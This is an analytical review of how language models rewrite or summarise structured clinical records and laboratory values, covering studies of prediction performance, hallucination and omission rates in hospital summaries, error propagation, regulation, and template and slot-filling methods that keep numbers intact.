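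The language models left out some features and invented others, although the researchers had tried to make them include everything. GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to one description and new data to others. On average, predictions based on each model's texts were worse than those based on the templates, even with many training examples. All three writing models are long out of date, and current ones would probably omit much less.

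Models given the damaged lists predicted badly with few or no training examples but, more surprisingly, caught up as the number of examples grew. Attaching values to the wrong names made a difference only up to 16 examples, and by 256 examples models given any of the damaged lists performed nearly as well as those given the best template.

The likely reason is that the errors were the same in every row. If a list always gives the patient's age under "cholesterol", a predictor can learn from examples what a high "cholesterol" means for the outcome. It can therefore predict well even from text that is wrong about every patient. It can't learn such a pattern when values are omitted from only some rows, which may be why the model-written texts never predicted as well.

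TabLLM's second experiment used data from a US health insurer to predict death, surgery and hospital admission. It has limited relevance here because the data listed diagnoses and procedures but no laboratory values, and only templates were used to produce the text. Cutting each patient's list to at most ten features made the predictions only slightly worse.

### Coarse labels and fine ones

Liu and colleagues also tested how much rewriting hospital notes affected predictions. They trained one set of prediction models on the original notes and another on the rewritten notes, then tested each set on the kind of text it was trained on.

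Three of the four tasks had a single answer per patient: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and the billing group that helps determine what the hospital is paid. On these, the rewritten notes predicted about as well as the originals. The fourth task was to assign every applicable diagnosis code from a list of about 8,000. The researchers scored it with micro F1, which combines precision and recall across all patients and codes:

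F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On this task the score fell by 4–10%. Rewriting the notes in chunks recovered most of the loss.

The stable readmission results are striking because those predictions used only discharge summaries, some of which are very long. In the few long notes that the team checked, Llama kept only about 31% of the facts when it rewrote each note whole. Most of the lost facts were evidently unnecessary for predicting readmission.

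Redundancy can explain this. Suppose that k separate facts in a record each reveal that a patient is very ill, and that each survives the rewriting with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r at 0.31, the chance that at least one relevant fact survives is 31% if the record has one, 84% if it has five and 98% if it has ten. A patient close to death usually has many abnormal findings, so the text can lose most of them and still show that the patient is in danger. But a code for high potassium may depend on a single line, such as the 5.9 mmol/L in the example record. If the paraphrase drops that line, the rest of the text may not show that potassium was high.

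Liu and colleagues also had a model rewrite its own output over five rounds. Readmission predictions stayed stable while diagnosis coding gradually got worse, so a hospital that monitored only readmission predictions would have missed the decline.

Training on rewritten text can improve a prediction model even though the text contains errors. When the researchers added rewritten notes to the original training notes, F1 for 391 rare diagnosis codes nearly tripled on human-written test notes, from 0.036 to 0.104, but remained very low. The extra notes probably helped by giving the model more varied examples of codes it had rarely seen.

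### Intensive care summaries that predict well

*Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of model-written text. Its system, Record2Vec, starts with 48 hours of intensive care data, including laboratory results, vital signs and treatments. A template lists every value with its hour, a language model summarises the list, and an embedding model encodes the summary as input for a small predictor. The aim is a predictor that still works at a hospital with different test names, units and practices.

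The researchers tested five kinds of prediction in three hospital datasets, which gives 15 comparisons. The predictor had to forecast the patient's measurements for the next 24 hours, the remaining length of stay, death in hospital, the use of two kinds of drug, and which of ten common blood tests doctors would order. Record2Vec was best or equal best on 13 of the 15, against six other methods that mostly used the numbers directly. According to the results table, it lost on length of stay in one dataset and on mortality in MIMIC, and tied on mortality in the third. (The paper's text says it won every task in MIMIC, which contradicts the table.)

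The count of 13 somewhat overstates how well Record2Vec performed. For the 12 tasks other than mortality, its published scores match the best of four prompts on each task, so no single version of the system achieved them all. Any one prompt would still have done well, coming first outright on seven to ten of those 12 tasks, compared with 11 for the best-of-four scores.

Record2Vec did even better when the researchers trained the predictor on one dataset and tested it on another. In the main table, it was best or tied for best in all ten such comparisons, tying with a rival method in two and with its own template version in a third.

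However, the summary doesn't account for all of this success. Ji and colleagues also gave the embedding model the full list of values, without a summary. Within a single dataset, the full list produced better results than the summaries from all three models on eight of the 15 tasks, but it rarely came first when the predictor was used at a different hospital.

Most of the benefit of summarising came from predicting length of stay. For a predictor trained on MIMIC and tested at another hospital, the average error in length of stay was 0.77 with template text and 0.49 with summaries. For mortality, drugs and blood tests, results with the two kinds of text differed by no more than 0.01. Results were similar for a predictor trained on the other dataset.

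Ji and colleagues suggest that exact numbers and local conventions help prediction within one hospital but hinder it at another. For example, a creatinine of 103 is close to normal in µmol/L, but a predictor that had only seen mg/dL would treat it as impossibly high. "Creatinine is slightly elevated" means much the same whichever unit a hospital uses. A strict count of value recall scores that sentence as an omission, but leaving out the number may be what makes the text portable between hospitals.

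### What the summaries kept

The template text averaged 6,107 tokens per patient. One prompt asked for a severity score for each organ system, and its summaries averaged 234 tokens. A summary of that length could hold only about 4% of the template text, even if it only copied lines from the record.

The paper prints one patient's record and four summaries of it, one for each prompt. The record has 19 laboratory results, each measured once. The table below shows how many of these results each summary gives as a number, alongside each prompt's average performance in the dataset the record appears to come from.

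| Prompt | Laboratory values stated | Error in length of stay | Recall for blood tests ordered | AUROC for mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most concise summary | 3 of 19 | 0.376 | 0.923 | 0.637 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 11 of 19 | 0.358 | 0.936 | 0.639 |
| Organ systems with severity scores | 0 of 19 | 0.365 | 0.923 | 0.640 |
| Trends over time | 0 of 19 | 0.371 | 0.931 | 0.630 |

One patient isn't enough to establish each prompt's average recall, and the printed trend summary breaks off before it reaches any laboratory results. Still, the prompts perform almost equally well on these three tasks, even though their summaries differ enormously in how many values they keep. (The paper's headline mortality scores are higher because they use the best of several prediction models.) Performance varied more in forecasting the next day's measurements, where the step-by-step prompt had the largest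 error of the four, although its printed summary kept the most laboratory values.

Some of the summaries are also wrong:

- The organ-system summary lists "pressors (PS)" among the treatments. Pressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. The dataset has a separate field for them, and PS covers exactly the hours with airway-pressure readings, so it almost certainly stands for pressure support, a ventilator setting.
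- The trend summary reports that airway pressure "decreased from 5.3 to 6.29" in the period after hour 39. This is a rise, and the record has no airway pressure readings after hour 38.
- The step-by-step summary calls the liver enzymes mildly elevated, while the concise one groups them with results that are stable or normal. The recorded values of 66, 22 and 17 are all normal by the usual adult ranges.

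Ji and colleagues analyze what information the embeddings gain or lose, but they measure it by how much the predictions improve over those from simpler methods. That measure can't show which values were preserved. They acknowledge that they didn't check the fidelity of individual features and that it is hard to say exactly what the summaries retain.

### Raw numbers against embeddings

Information can also be lost after the text is complete, when a model turns it into an embedding. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) examined this step in *When Raw Data Prevails*. Their templates listed the distinct values of each test in time order, so the text lost little. They trained XGBoost, a popular prediction method for tabular data, on the raw numbers or the embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for intensive care patients in MIMIC.

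| Outcome | Raw numbers | Llama 3 embeddings | Mistral embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.920 | 0.856 | 0.842 |
| Death in hospital | 0.898 | 0.831 | 0.807 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.769 | 0.704 | 0.724 |

Models using the raw numbers predicted clearly better than models using the embeddings, and they improved much more with additional training data. In a smaller dataset of 660 patients whose condition had worsened, the gap depended on the diagnosis. For sepsis, raw numbers and Mistral embeddings were practically equal (0.712 and 0.711). For heart failure with fluid overload, Llama 3 embeddings scored higher than raw numbers (0.638 and 0.585), though with so few patients the difference could easily be chance.

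Newer embedding models have come closer to matching conventional models. In their study of language models as record encoders, Hegselmann and colleagues gave a Qwen3 embedding model a plain list of each patient's latest entries. It reached an average AUROC of 0.769 over 15 tasks, compared with 0.777 for a conventional model trained on counts of medical events and numeric values. With only eight training examples per class, the embeddings did significantly better than the conventional model on eight of the 15 tasks and worse on none.

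With all the training data, the conventional model did significantly better on three tasks: predicting low platelets, low sodium and anaemia. Exact numbers may still matter most for predicting laboratory findings, although the embeddings were better at predicting low blood sugar.

The researchers also removed one category of data at a time. Leaving out diagnoses, drugs or procedures had little effect, presumably because other entries contained similar information. Leaving out laboratory results clearly harmed the prediction of future laboratory results. The rewritten notes showed the same contrast between coarse and fine predictions, but here the text came from a structured record.

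Old values also made predictions worse. When the list gave the first entry for each code instead of the latest, the AUROC for predicting laboratory results fell from 0.842 to 0.715. Outdated laboratory values can't explain the whole drop, because the change affected every type of entry and some first entries may have been years old. But a paraphrase that presents an old value as current contains the same kind of error.

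### Training the rewriter to help the predictor

If the text exists only to support a prediction, developers can train the rewriting model for that purpose. Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages in *ReToP*. They first built many paraphrases from samples of each record's features, selected those most useful for typical prediction tasks, and trained the rewriting model to produce similar text. They then trained the rewriting model and the predictor together, scoring each rewritten record by how much it helped the predictor reach the right answer.

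On MIMIC data, the best version of ReToP had an AUROC of 0.719 for mortality, compared with 0.642 for the best competing method. The gains were much smaller for readmission (0.721 against 0.710) and length of stay (0.806 against 0.804). On data from other sources, with only the predictor retrained, ReToP and a standard text classifier were nearly equal.

The joint training doesn't directly reward the rewriter for keeping a creatinine value that doesn't help the prediction. In principle, a rewriter could raise its score by dropping the laboratory results and describing the patient as critically ill. The first training stage may limit this, because the paraphrases it uses are meant to cover the main features of the original record. The abstract describes the rewritten records as faithful, but the results tables in this short French account of the work report only prediction performance.

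### Why good prediction does not show that the text is faithful

Information theory gives a precise way to separate the two properties. Let X be the record, T the text and Y the outcome, and let I stand for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If the text comes only from the record, then:

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

The text can't contain more information about the patient's outcome than the record does, although it may present that information in a form that a small predictor can use more easily. A text that keeps all of that information is ideal for prediction, even if it drops almost everything else. If an outcome depended only on whether potassium was above 6, a text consisting of "yes" or "no" would predict it as well as the full record, even though its value recall would be zero.

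False text can also give a predictor as much information as the original record. In TabLLM's experiment with wrong column names, each column's values were all still there and always appeared under the same wrong name, so the predictor lost no information. A person reading one of those lists would have been misinformed about every item.

Rare errors are hard to detect for another reason, which is that prediction scores are averages. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. Suppose it is 0.90, and the paraphrase then ruins the text for one in every 100 patients who will die, so that their scores become random. The new AUROC is:

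0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.896

A drop of 0.004 would fall within the uncertainty of most of these studies, even though one in 100 dying patients would no longer have a meaningful risk estimate. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen3 embeddings' average score runs from 0.744 to 0.794.

Poor prediction also doesn't show that a text is unfaithful. The templates in Gao and colleagues' study kept nearly all the values, but the embeddings still did worse than the raw numbers. A drop in performance is more informative when researchers change only the text, as Liu and colleagues did, especially if the task depends on small details.

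The difference matters most when a person reads text written for a predictor. The summary that mentions "pressors (PS)" may work well as input to an embedding model, but a doctor would conclude from it that the patient had needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure.

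## What happens when clinicians and patients rely on the paraphrase?

Most altered values would probably never harm anyone, because a doctor makes the same decision at a sodium of 139 as at 140. The dangerous errors are those that move a value across a threshold at which doctors act, or that go unnoticed until the text reaches someone who can't check it.

### When rounding changes a decision

Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, largely from a rise in creatinine. Under the international guideline, KDIGO (2012), a rise qualifies if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or takes creatinine to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days. Low urine output also qualifies. Merck Manuals' *Staging Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury (KDIGO 2012)* lists three stages of severity. Stage 1 is a rise of 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5–1.9 times the baseline, and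 stage 2 is a rise to 2–2.9 times the baseline.

Doctors rely mainly on the haemoglobin level when deciding whether to give a blood transfusion. *Red Blood Cell Transfusion* (2023), a guideline from the transfusion association AABB, draws on a review of 45 randomised trials with 20,599 adults. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that doctors should consider a transfusion for hospitalised adults when haemoglobin is below 7 g/dL. They may use a threshold of 7.5 g/dL for patients having heart surgery, and 8 g/dL for those having orthopaedic surgery or with existing cardiovascular disease.

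The table applies these criteria to the example record and some invented variants, with the first creatinine as the baseline and 7 g/dL as the transfusion threshold.

| Recorded value | Text | Conclusion from the record | Conclusion from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, then 1.6 the next day | "1, then 2" | Stage 1 kidney injury | Stage 2 kidney injury |
| Creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, then 1.6 the next day | "Mildly raised creatinine" | Stage 1 kidney injury | Impossible to tell |
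| Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, then 1.4 the next day | "1 on both days" | Stage 1 kidney injury | No kidney injury |
| Haemoglobin 6.8 g/dL | "7" | Consider transfusion | Above the range for transfusion |
| Haemoglobin 7.4 g/dL | "7" | Above the range for transfusion | Above the range for transfusion |
| Haemoglobin 13.6 g/dL | "14" | No transfusion | No transfusion |

"Mildly raised creatinine" would also describe a patient whose creatinine had been 1.6 for years. The diagnosis also depends on the dates. The second value in the example record is only 1.33 times the first, so the diagnosis depends entirely on the rise of 0.4 mg/dL within 48 hours. The same two values would not have been enough for a diagnosis if the samples had been taken five days apart.

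Rounding to the nearest unit u can shift a single value by up to u/2 and the difference between two values by up to u. Rounding creatinine to whole mg/dL can therefore change the difference between two results by up to 1 mg/dL, when a rise of 0.3 mg/dL matters. Rounding to one decimal place can still make a smaller rise appear to reach 0.3. For example, a rise from 1.14 to 1.36 mg/dL is 0.22, but the rounded values, 1.1 and 1.4, differ by 0.3.

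Rounding the haemoglobin of 7.4 in the example record to 7 doesn't move it across any of the three transfusion thresholds. But a doctor who reads "7" can't tell whether the laboratory reported 7.4 or 6.8. A doctor about to order blood would probably look up the original result, but one who concludes from the "7" that no transfusion is necessary has less reason to look.

KDIGO has put a draft update of its criteria out for public review but has not yet published the final version, and the clinical reference site iatroX still treats the 2012 guideline as current. In the draft, KDIGO (2026) asks doctors to establish a baseline creatinine for every patient with suspected or confirmed acute kidney injury. A summary that keeps only the latest creatinine leaves out a value that may supply this baseline.

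### Potential harm in emergency summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors score how harmful a model's errors could be. They randomly selected 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, by patients who went home afterwards. 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarized the visits from the doctors' notes, which are prose rather than tables. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note.

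| Share of summaries | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors at all | 33% | 10% |
| At least one statement that contradicts the note | 10% | 36% |
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one relevant omission | 47% | 50% |

The newer model contradicted the note far less often but left out relevant information almost as often as the older one.

A senior emergency physician then scored each GPT-4 error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The average was 0.57, below the level for temporary distress or inconvenience. Contradictions averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Omissions were therefore about as risky as contradictions, and they appeared in nearly five times as many summaries.

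Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm. In the worst, which scored 6, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency response for stroke, and another left out a measured eye pressure, which is the closest of the three errors to a lost laboratory value.

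The stroke error may be weak evidence about real hospitals, because GPT-4 was filling a gap left by the software that removes identifying details. Of its 48 hallucinations, 15 were of this kind, and a hospital using its own intact notes would not have such gaps. However, the sample excluded patients sick enough to be admitted, whose records are longer and whose decisions are often more urgent. The scores also reflect one physician's judgment of potential harm rather than actual outcomes. The residents checked ten parts of the summary, including laboratory results, but most errors were in other parts, particularly the plan and the physical examination.

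A very small error can matter if it makes a patient's symptoms fit a familiar diagnosis. In a 2024 commentary described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, Katherine Goodman of the University of Maryland gave the example of a chest X-ray report that mentioned chills and a dry cough. ChatGPT's summary added "fever", which might lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia.

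### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, a tool from the records company Epic that hospitals already use. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals. A program split the summaries into single claims and checked them for hallucinations. In the 671 summaries not used to develop or validate the program, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims, or about seven of the 60 claims in a typical summary.

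The program agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims, but they checked only 295 claims from five summaries. If all the disagreements were false alarms and the same rate held for every claim, the share of hallucinated claims would fall from 12% to roughly 9%. The result also depends on how strictly the program treats reasonable inferences, as it did in the Augnito study. Yesil Science gives no separate figure for laboratory values, so the 12% can't be read as the share of wrong test results.

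On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Many notes in a hospital record are old or repetitive, so this isn't an omission rate, though Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking. But a doctor may not know which notes the tool used, and may take the absence of a finding to mean there was none. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a similar limitation in an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego, which worked from selected notes and had room for 8,192 tokens of input and output combined.

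When the researchers had the seven-hospital tool write each summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors caring for one patient could therefore read different accounts of the same record.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the 45.9% as evidence of scepticism, but it is also rather high for text with about seven flagged claims per summary.

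### Which errors doctors catch

Hospitals generally expect a clinician to review a draft before signing it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested how well this works in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers assigned 153 children to discharge documents based on either ordinary templates or drafts from a language model run on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts.

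Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). An invented finding stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion is harder to notice because it often sounds plausible, as "pressors" did for "PS" in the intensive care summary.

Reviewers rated no discrepancy in the final documents as seriously consequential, but with only 58 model-assisted documents, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Yesil reports no separate counts for omissions or laboratory values. A haemoglobin of 6.5 taken from the HbA1c row would probably behave more like a wrong abbreviation than an invented finding, because it fits the sentence and the patient, but that is a guess.

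*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool in Epic's software on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the model's text than of text by physicians, yet senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as model drafts. The lighter editing evidently did not mean that the model's drafts were better. The findings raised concerns about automation bias, the tendency to trust polished output from a machine and overlook its mistakes.

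Some developers have decided that human review isn't enough to make a model's numbers safe. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that a team in Taiwan built for nurses' handover notes. The model sometimes wrote an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team tightened the prompt and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

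### Why omissions are harder to notice

A reader can question a wrong value because it is on the page and may contradict another sentence or what the reader remembers of the patient, but an omitted value leaves nothing on the page to question.

Omissions also take much more work to check for than errors in the results a summary includes. Suppose a record holds 240 results and the summary gives 10 of them. A doctor can check those 10 by looking them up, but checking for omissions requires reading the other 230 and deciding whether any belonged in the summary. A doctor who did that would have little need for the summary. Even reviewers with time and the source in front of them find omissions harder to judge. The residents in the San Francisco study initially agreed on 95.8% of their decisions about inaccuracies and 91.9% of those about omissions.

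Editing may even make a draft less complete. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes for 50 cases, 300 by hand and 300 with a model's draft. Raters scored completeness from 1 to 5. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that handwritten notes scored 4.03, the model's raw drafts 4.34, and the drafts after doctors had edited them 4.23. The doctors may have cut details they thought unnecessary, but their review did not make the notes more complete on average. The edited notes were more complete than the handwritten ones only because the raw drafts already scored well above them.

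Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London is testing AI-assisted discharge summaries as part of a government programme, and some senior British doctors have warned that the summaries could lose clinically relevant information, according to *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026).

The risk depends on who reads the text. A doctor who has treated the patient all week may remember a haemoglobin of 6.8 and notice that it is missing. The patient and a family doctor who receives only the discharge letter have no such memory to check the letter against.

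### How an error spreads

Clinicians copied text between notes long before language models existed, and they now copy model-written text too. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Dutch academic hospital in which staff copied text from the model's drafts into discharge letters. Such letters become part of the record, which a later model may use as input. The UC San Diego tool, for example, used discharge summaries as one of its three kinds of source.

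An invented case shows how this could go wrong:

1. The laboratory reports a haemoglobin of 6.8 g/dL.
2. A model's summary gives it as 7.
3. A doctor copies "haemoglobin 7" into the discharge letter.
4. At the next admission, a second model reads the letter and writes, "Haemoglobin was previously above the range for transfusion."

The second model reproduces the letter accurately, so checking its text against the letter would not reveal the mistake. Only a comparison with the laboratory table would. By then two or three documents contain the same wrong value, and a reader could easily mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

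Omissions accumulate as well. If each rewriting keeps any given value with probability r, and each model sees only the previous text, the chance that the value survives k rewritings is:

P(value survives) = rᵏ

If each rewriting preserves a laboratory value with probability r, the value has an 86% chance of surviving three rewritings when r is 0.95 and a 51% chance when r is 0.8. A later model can't restore a lost or altered value unless it has access to the laboratory table.

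Models are not good at stopping such errors. Eyal Klang and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York found that models tend to accept false claims written in confident medical language, HIT Consultant (2026) reports. A realistic discharge summary is written in that kind of language, so a tool that summarises old notes might repeat a mistake and make it more prominent. None of these studies followed a wrong laboratory value from one document to the next, so how often such values are carried over is unknown.

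### Errors in summaries by people

Doctors' own summaries also contain errors, and sometimes the alternative to a flawed draft is no summary at all. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that of 1,065 patients who left a Dutch hospital in one week of April 2025, only 300 had a finalised discharge letter written by a physician. Williams and colleagues cite research in which patients without a summary had a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. The missing summaries may not have caused the readmissions, since busy wards and complicated patients could explain both.

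The comparison most favourable to the model comes from Imperial College London. Its researchers collected summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half by the original clinicians. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the model's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. They also rated the model's summaries more accurate, more complete and less likely to contain potentially harmful errors or omissions. Some of the model's summaries did contain incorrect information.

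*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco, had a less favourable result. Reviewers rated the physicians' and the model's summaries as similar in quality and preferred them equally often. But the model's summaries contained more errors, and their average potential for harm, though low, was 0.84 on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries.

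*Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* compared one-line summaries of 99 emergency visits. Reviewers preferred the model's summary in 50.5% of cases and the physician's in 38.4%, but with so few visits this difference could be due to chance. They also found that physicians sometimes left out key details.

These comparisons measure whole summaries, so they don't show whether a model or a doctor is more likely to get a particular value, such as a creatinine, wrong. A model could make that error more often even if its summaries are better overall. Doctors also alter values, for example when they round a result to "Hb 7".

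### Time saved

Clinicians tend to think these tools save more time than they do. In a small pilot at Stanford, more than 65% of clinicians believed they had saved time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, TechTarget reports. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that errors were rare and that burnout fell significantly. But only ten physicians answered the burnout survey, and two of them had higher burnout scores than before.

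Other projects have measured larger time savings. In the Korean study, the median time to write an emergency discharge note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Scout, a tool at Duke University, answers questions about a patient's record, including laboratory results, and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that Scout cut task time by 37.6% in a randomised trial across seven specialties. Evaluators who didn't know which answers came from Scout rated its answers more complete and found no meaningful loss of accuracy.

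A manual review of 187 claims made by Scout found no fabrication, which is consistent with a true fabrication rate of up to about 1.6%. Other errors, such as reporting a real creatinine value from the wrong day, would not count as fabrication.

Doctors who look up every value in a draft may lose most of the 2.9 minutes it saves, but if they skip this check, they accept any errors the draft contains.

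### What patients gain

Patients may get text that is easier to read, but simpler text doesn't guarantee better understanding. *Study* (Spangler, 2026), an article in the newspaper Newsday, reports that Stony Brook University researchers found AI wrote simpler and more concise care plans than doctors did for patients leaving hospital. In the paediatric trial, the researchers later measured how well families' understanding matched the child's record and found practically no difference between the two kinds of document (−0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

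That measure has an advantage over a readability score because it compares what a family understood with the record, so a family that perfectly understood a wrong document would score badly. Few patients can check a document against the record themselves. Even those who can see their laboratory results online may not know that haemoglobin values of 6.8 and 7.4 could lead to different treatment.

### Regulation and incident reporting

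In the United States, a tool that summarises records can fall outside the rules for medical devices. In her 2024 commentary, Goodman pointed out that such a tool produces language, not a prediction or a numerical estimate of disease, so it doesn't clearly count as a device. She argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2022 guidance on decision support software, had unintentionally shown developers how to avoid regulation, and that the agency would need new powers from Congress to regulate most summarising models. The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026, so her reading applies to the earlier version.

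Goodman also argued that the line between summarising and advising depends on the prompt. A request to summarise a patient's history "relevant to the risk of heart failure" requires the model to judge what bears on that risk, and she wanted the FDA to make clear that such requests turn the model into a medical device. In her own test, ChatGPT's summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions varied in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a possible heart attack or pneumonia. No comprehensive standards existed at the time, and she called for standards that cover small but clinically important errors, and for clinical testing before widespread use.

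Hospitals also run their own checks. Before Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, its security office spent about four months examining whether patient data could leak and whether users could misuse the model. Its compliance office and a committee for decision support software then approved Scout. In a separate assessment, Duke checked whether the answers were clinically correct. Clinicians had to complete a course that took about 11 minutes on average.

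Reporting of errors in tools already in use has lagged and has only recently begun to improve. Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, reports that the patient-safety organisation ECRI now lets healthcare providers report AI-related risks through its network. Such reports can reveal new kinds of error, but not how common each kind is, because people report only what they notice. In the paediatric trial, the drafts contained 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrong abbreviations. Doctors corrected 18 of the additions but only 6 of the abbreviations, so if they had reported every error they corrected, additions would have looked three times as common. Missing laboratory values would probably be even more under-reported.

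## Which methods keep the numbers intact?

The safest way to keep a laboratory value intact is to have a program copy it from the table, so that the language model never writes the digits. Other methods leave more of the writing to the model and rely on instructions, automatic checks or the reader to prevent or catch its mistakes. Few researchers have tested these methods on laboratory values, so much of the evidence comes from other material, including basketball reports.

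### Templates

A template copies every value by fixed rules, so it can't invent a sodium result or swap two digits.

A template can still contain a faulty rule, such as one that ignores comparators like "<" in every patient's results. Such errors are fairly easy to find, because a programmer can run the template on a few invented records with features such as a missing value, a "<" sign or an unusual unit, and compare the output with the correct text. Correcting the rule removes the error for every patient.

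Templates take a lot of work to build and are dull to read. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* that careful templates can guarantee that no content is invented, but that each suits only a particular kind of data and may sound robotic. A patient with 240 results would get 240 nearly identical sentences. Grouping the results by test could reduce these to 20 lines such as "Creatinine (mg/dL): 1.2 on day 1, 1.6 on day 2", but the text would then be almost a table again.

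Having a model polish the template's text removes the guarantee, as the 3% error rate in Bateni and Abdolali's audit shows.

### Slots for the values

SymGen, the method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues propose, lets the model write the sentences but not the values. Where a value belongs, the model writes the name of a field in braces, and a program replaces the name with the field's contents. For the example record, a version of this method could work as follows:

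1. A program gives each of the six results a name, such as {potassium} or {creatinine day 1}. The name stands for the whole result, including any sign, unit and day.
2. The model receives the names and results and writes, "Creatinine rose from {creatinine day 1} to {creatinine day 2}. Potassium is high at {potassium} and haemoglobin is low at {haemoglobin}. HbA1c is {HbA1c} and troponin is {troponin}."
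3. The program checks that every name exists and that there are no digits outside the braces, except in test names such as HbA1c.
4. The program fills the slots. The text now reads, "Creatinine rose from 1.2 mg/dL on day 1 to 1.6 mg/dL on day 2", and so on, ending with "troponin is below 6 ng/L".
5. The program compares the names in the text with its list of six and reports any that are missing.

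The model can no longer write 9.5 for 5.9, lose the word "below" or change mmol/L to mg/dL. It can still make other mistakes:

| What the model writes | What the reader sees | How the error can come to light |
|---|---|---|
| "Haemoglobin is {HbA1c}" | "Haemoglobin is 6.5%" | A reader may notice the unit |
| "Creatinine fell from {creatinine day 1} to {creatinine day 2}" | "Creatinine fell from 1.2 mg/dL on day 1 to 1.6 mg/dL on day 2" | The sentence contradicts itself |
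| "Potassium is normal at {potassium}" | "Potassium is normal at 5.9 mmol/L" | A reader must know the normal range |
| "Sodium is {sodium}" | Nothing, because the program rejects the text | The name isn't on the list |
| No slot for HbA1c | No mention of HbA1c | The program reports a missing name |

A programmer can prevent some of these errors by having each slot print the test's name along with its value. If the model then picks the wrong slot, "HbA1c 6.5%" appears in an odd place, but the text doesn't report a false haemoglobin result. The program can also use the laboratory's reference range to choose the word "high" or "normal". Each of these changes leaves less of the wording to the model, so the text becomes more like a template.

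Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen on basketball reports, which draw on long tables of statistics. Three of the researchers checked the slots in reports on 20 games and found that GPT-3.5 had chosen the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. If errors were independent, about 58% of texts with 240 laboratory values would have every slot right at GPT-3.5's rate and 32% at GPT-4's. Both models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

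Depending on the model and prompt, up to 4% of the basketball reports had at least one slot that the program couldn't fill and printed as "undefined". In one setting, 2% of the reports failed completely. A program can detect these failures and ask the model to try again.

Slots may also make a text slightly less complete. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries of famous scientists, some with deliberately altered facts, and a model then answered questions using only the text. When the prompt included two examples, texts written with slots lacked an answer to 6.8% of the questions, compared with 5.5% for texts written without them. The share of exactly correct answers was almost the same, at 78.6% with slots and 79.3% without.

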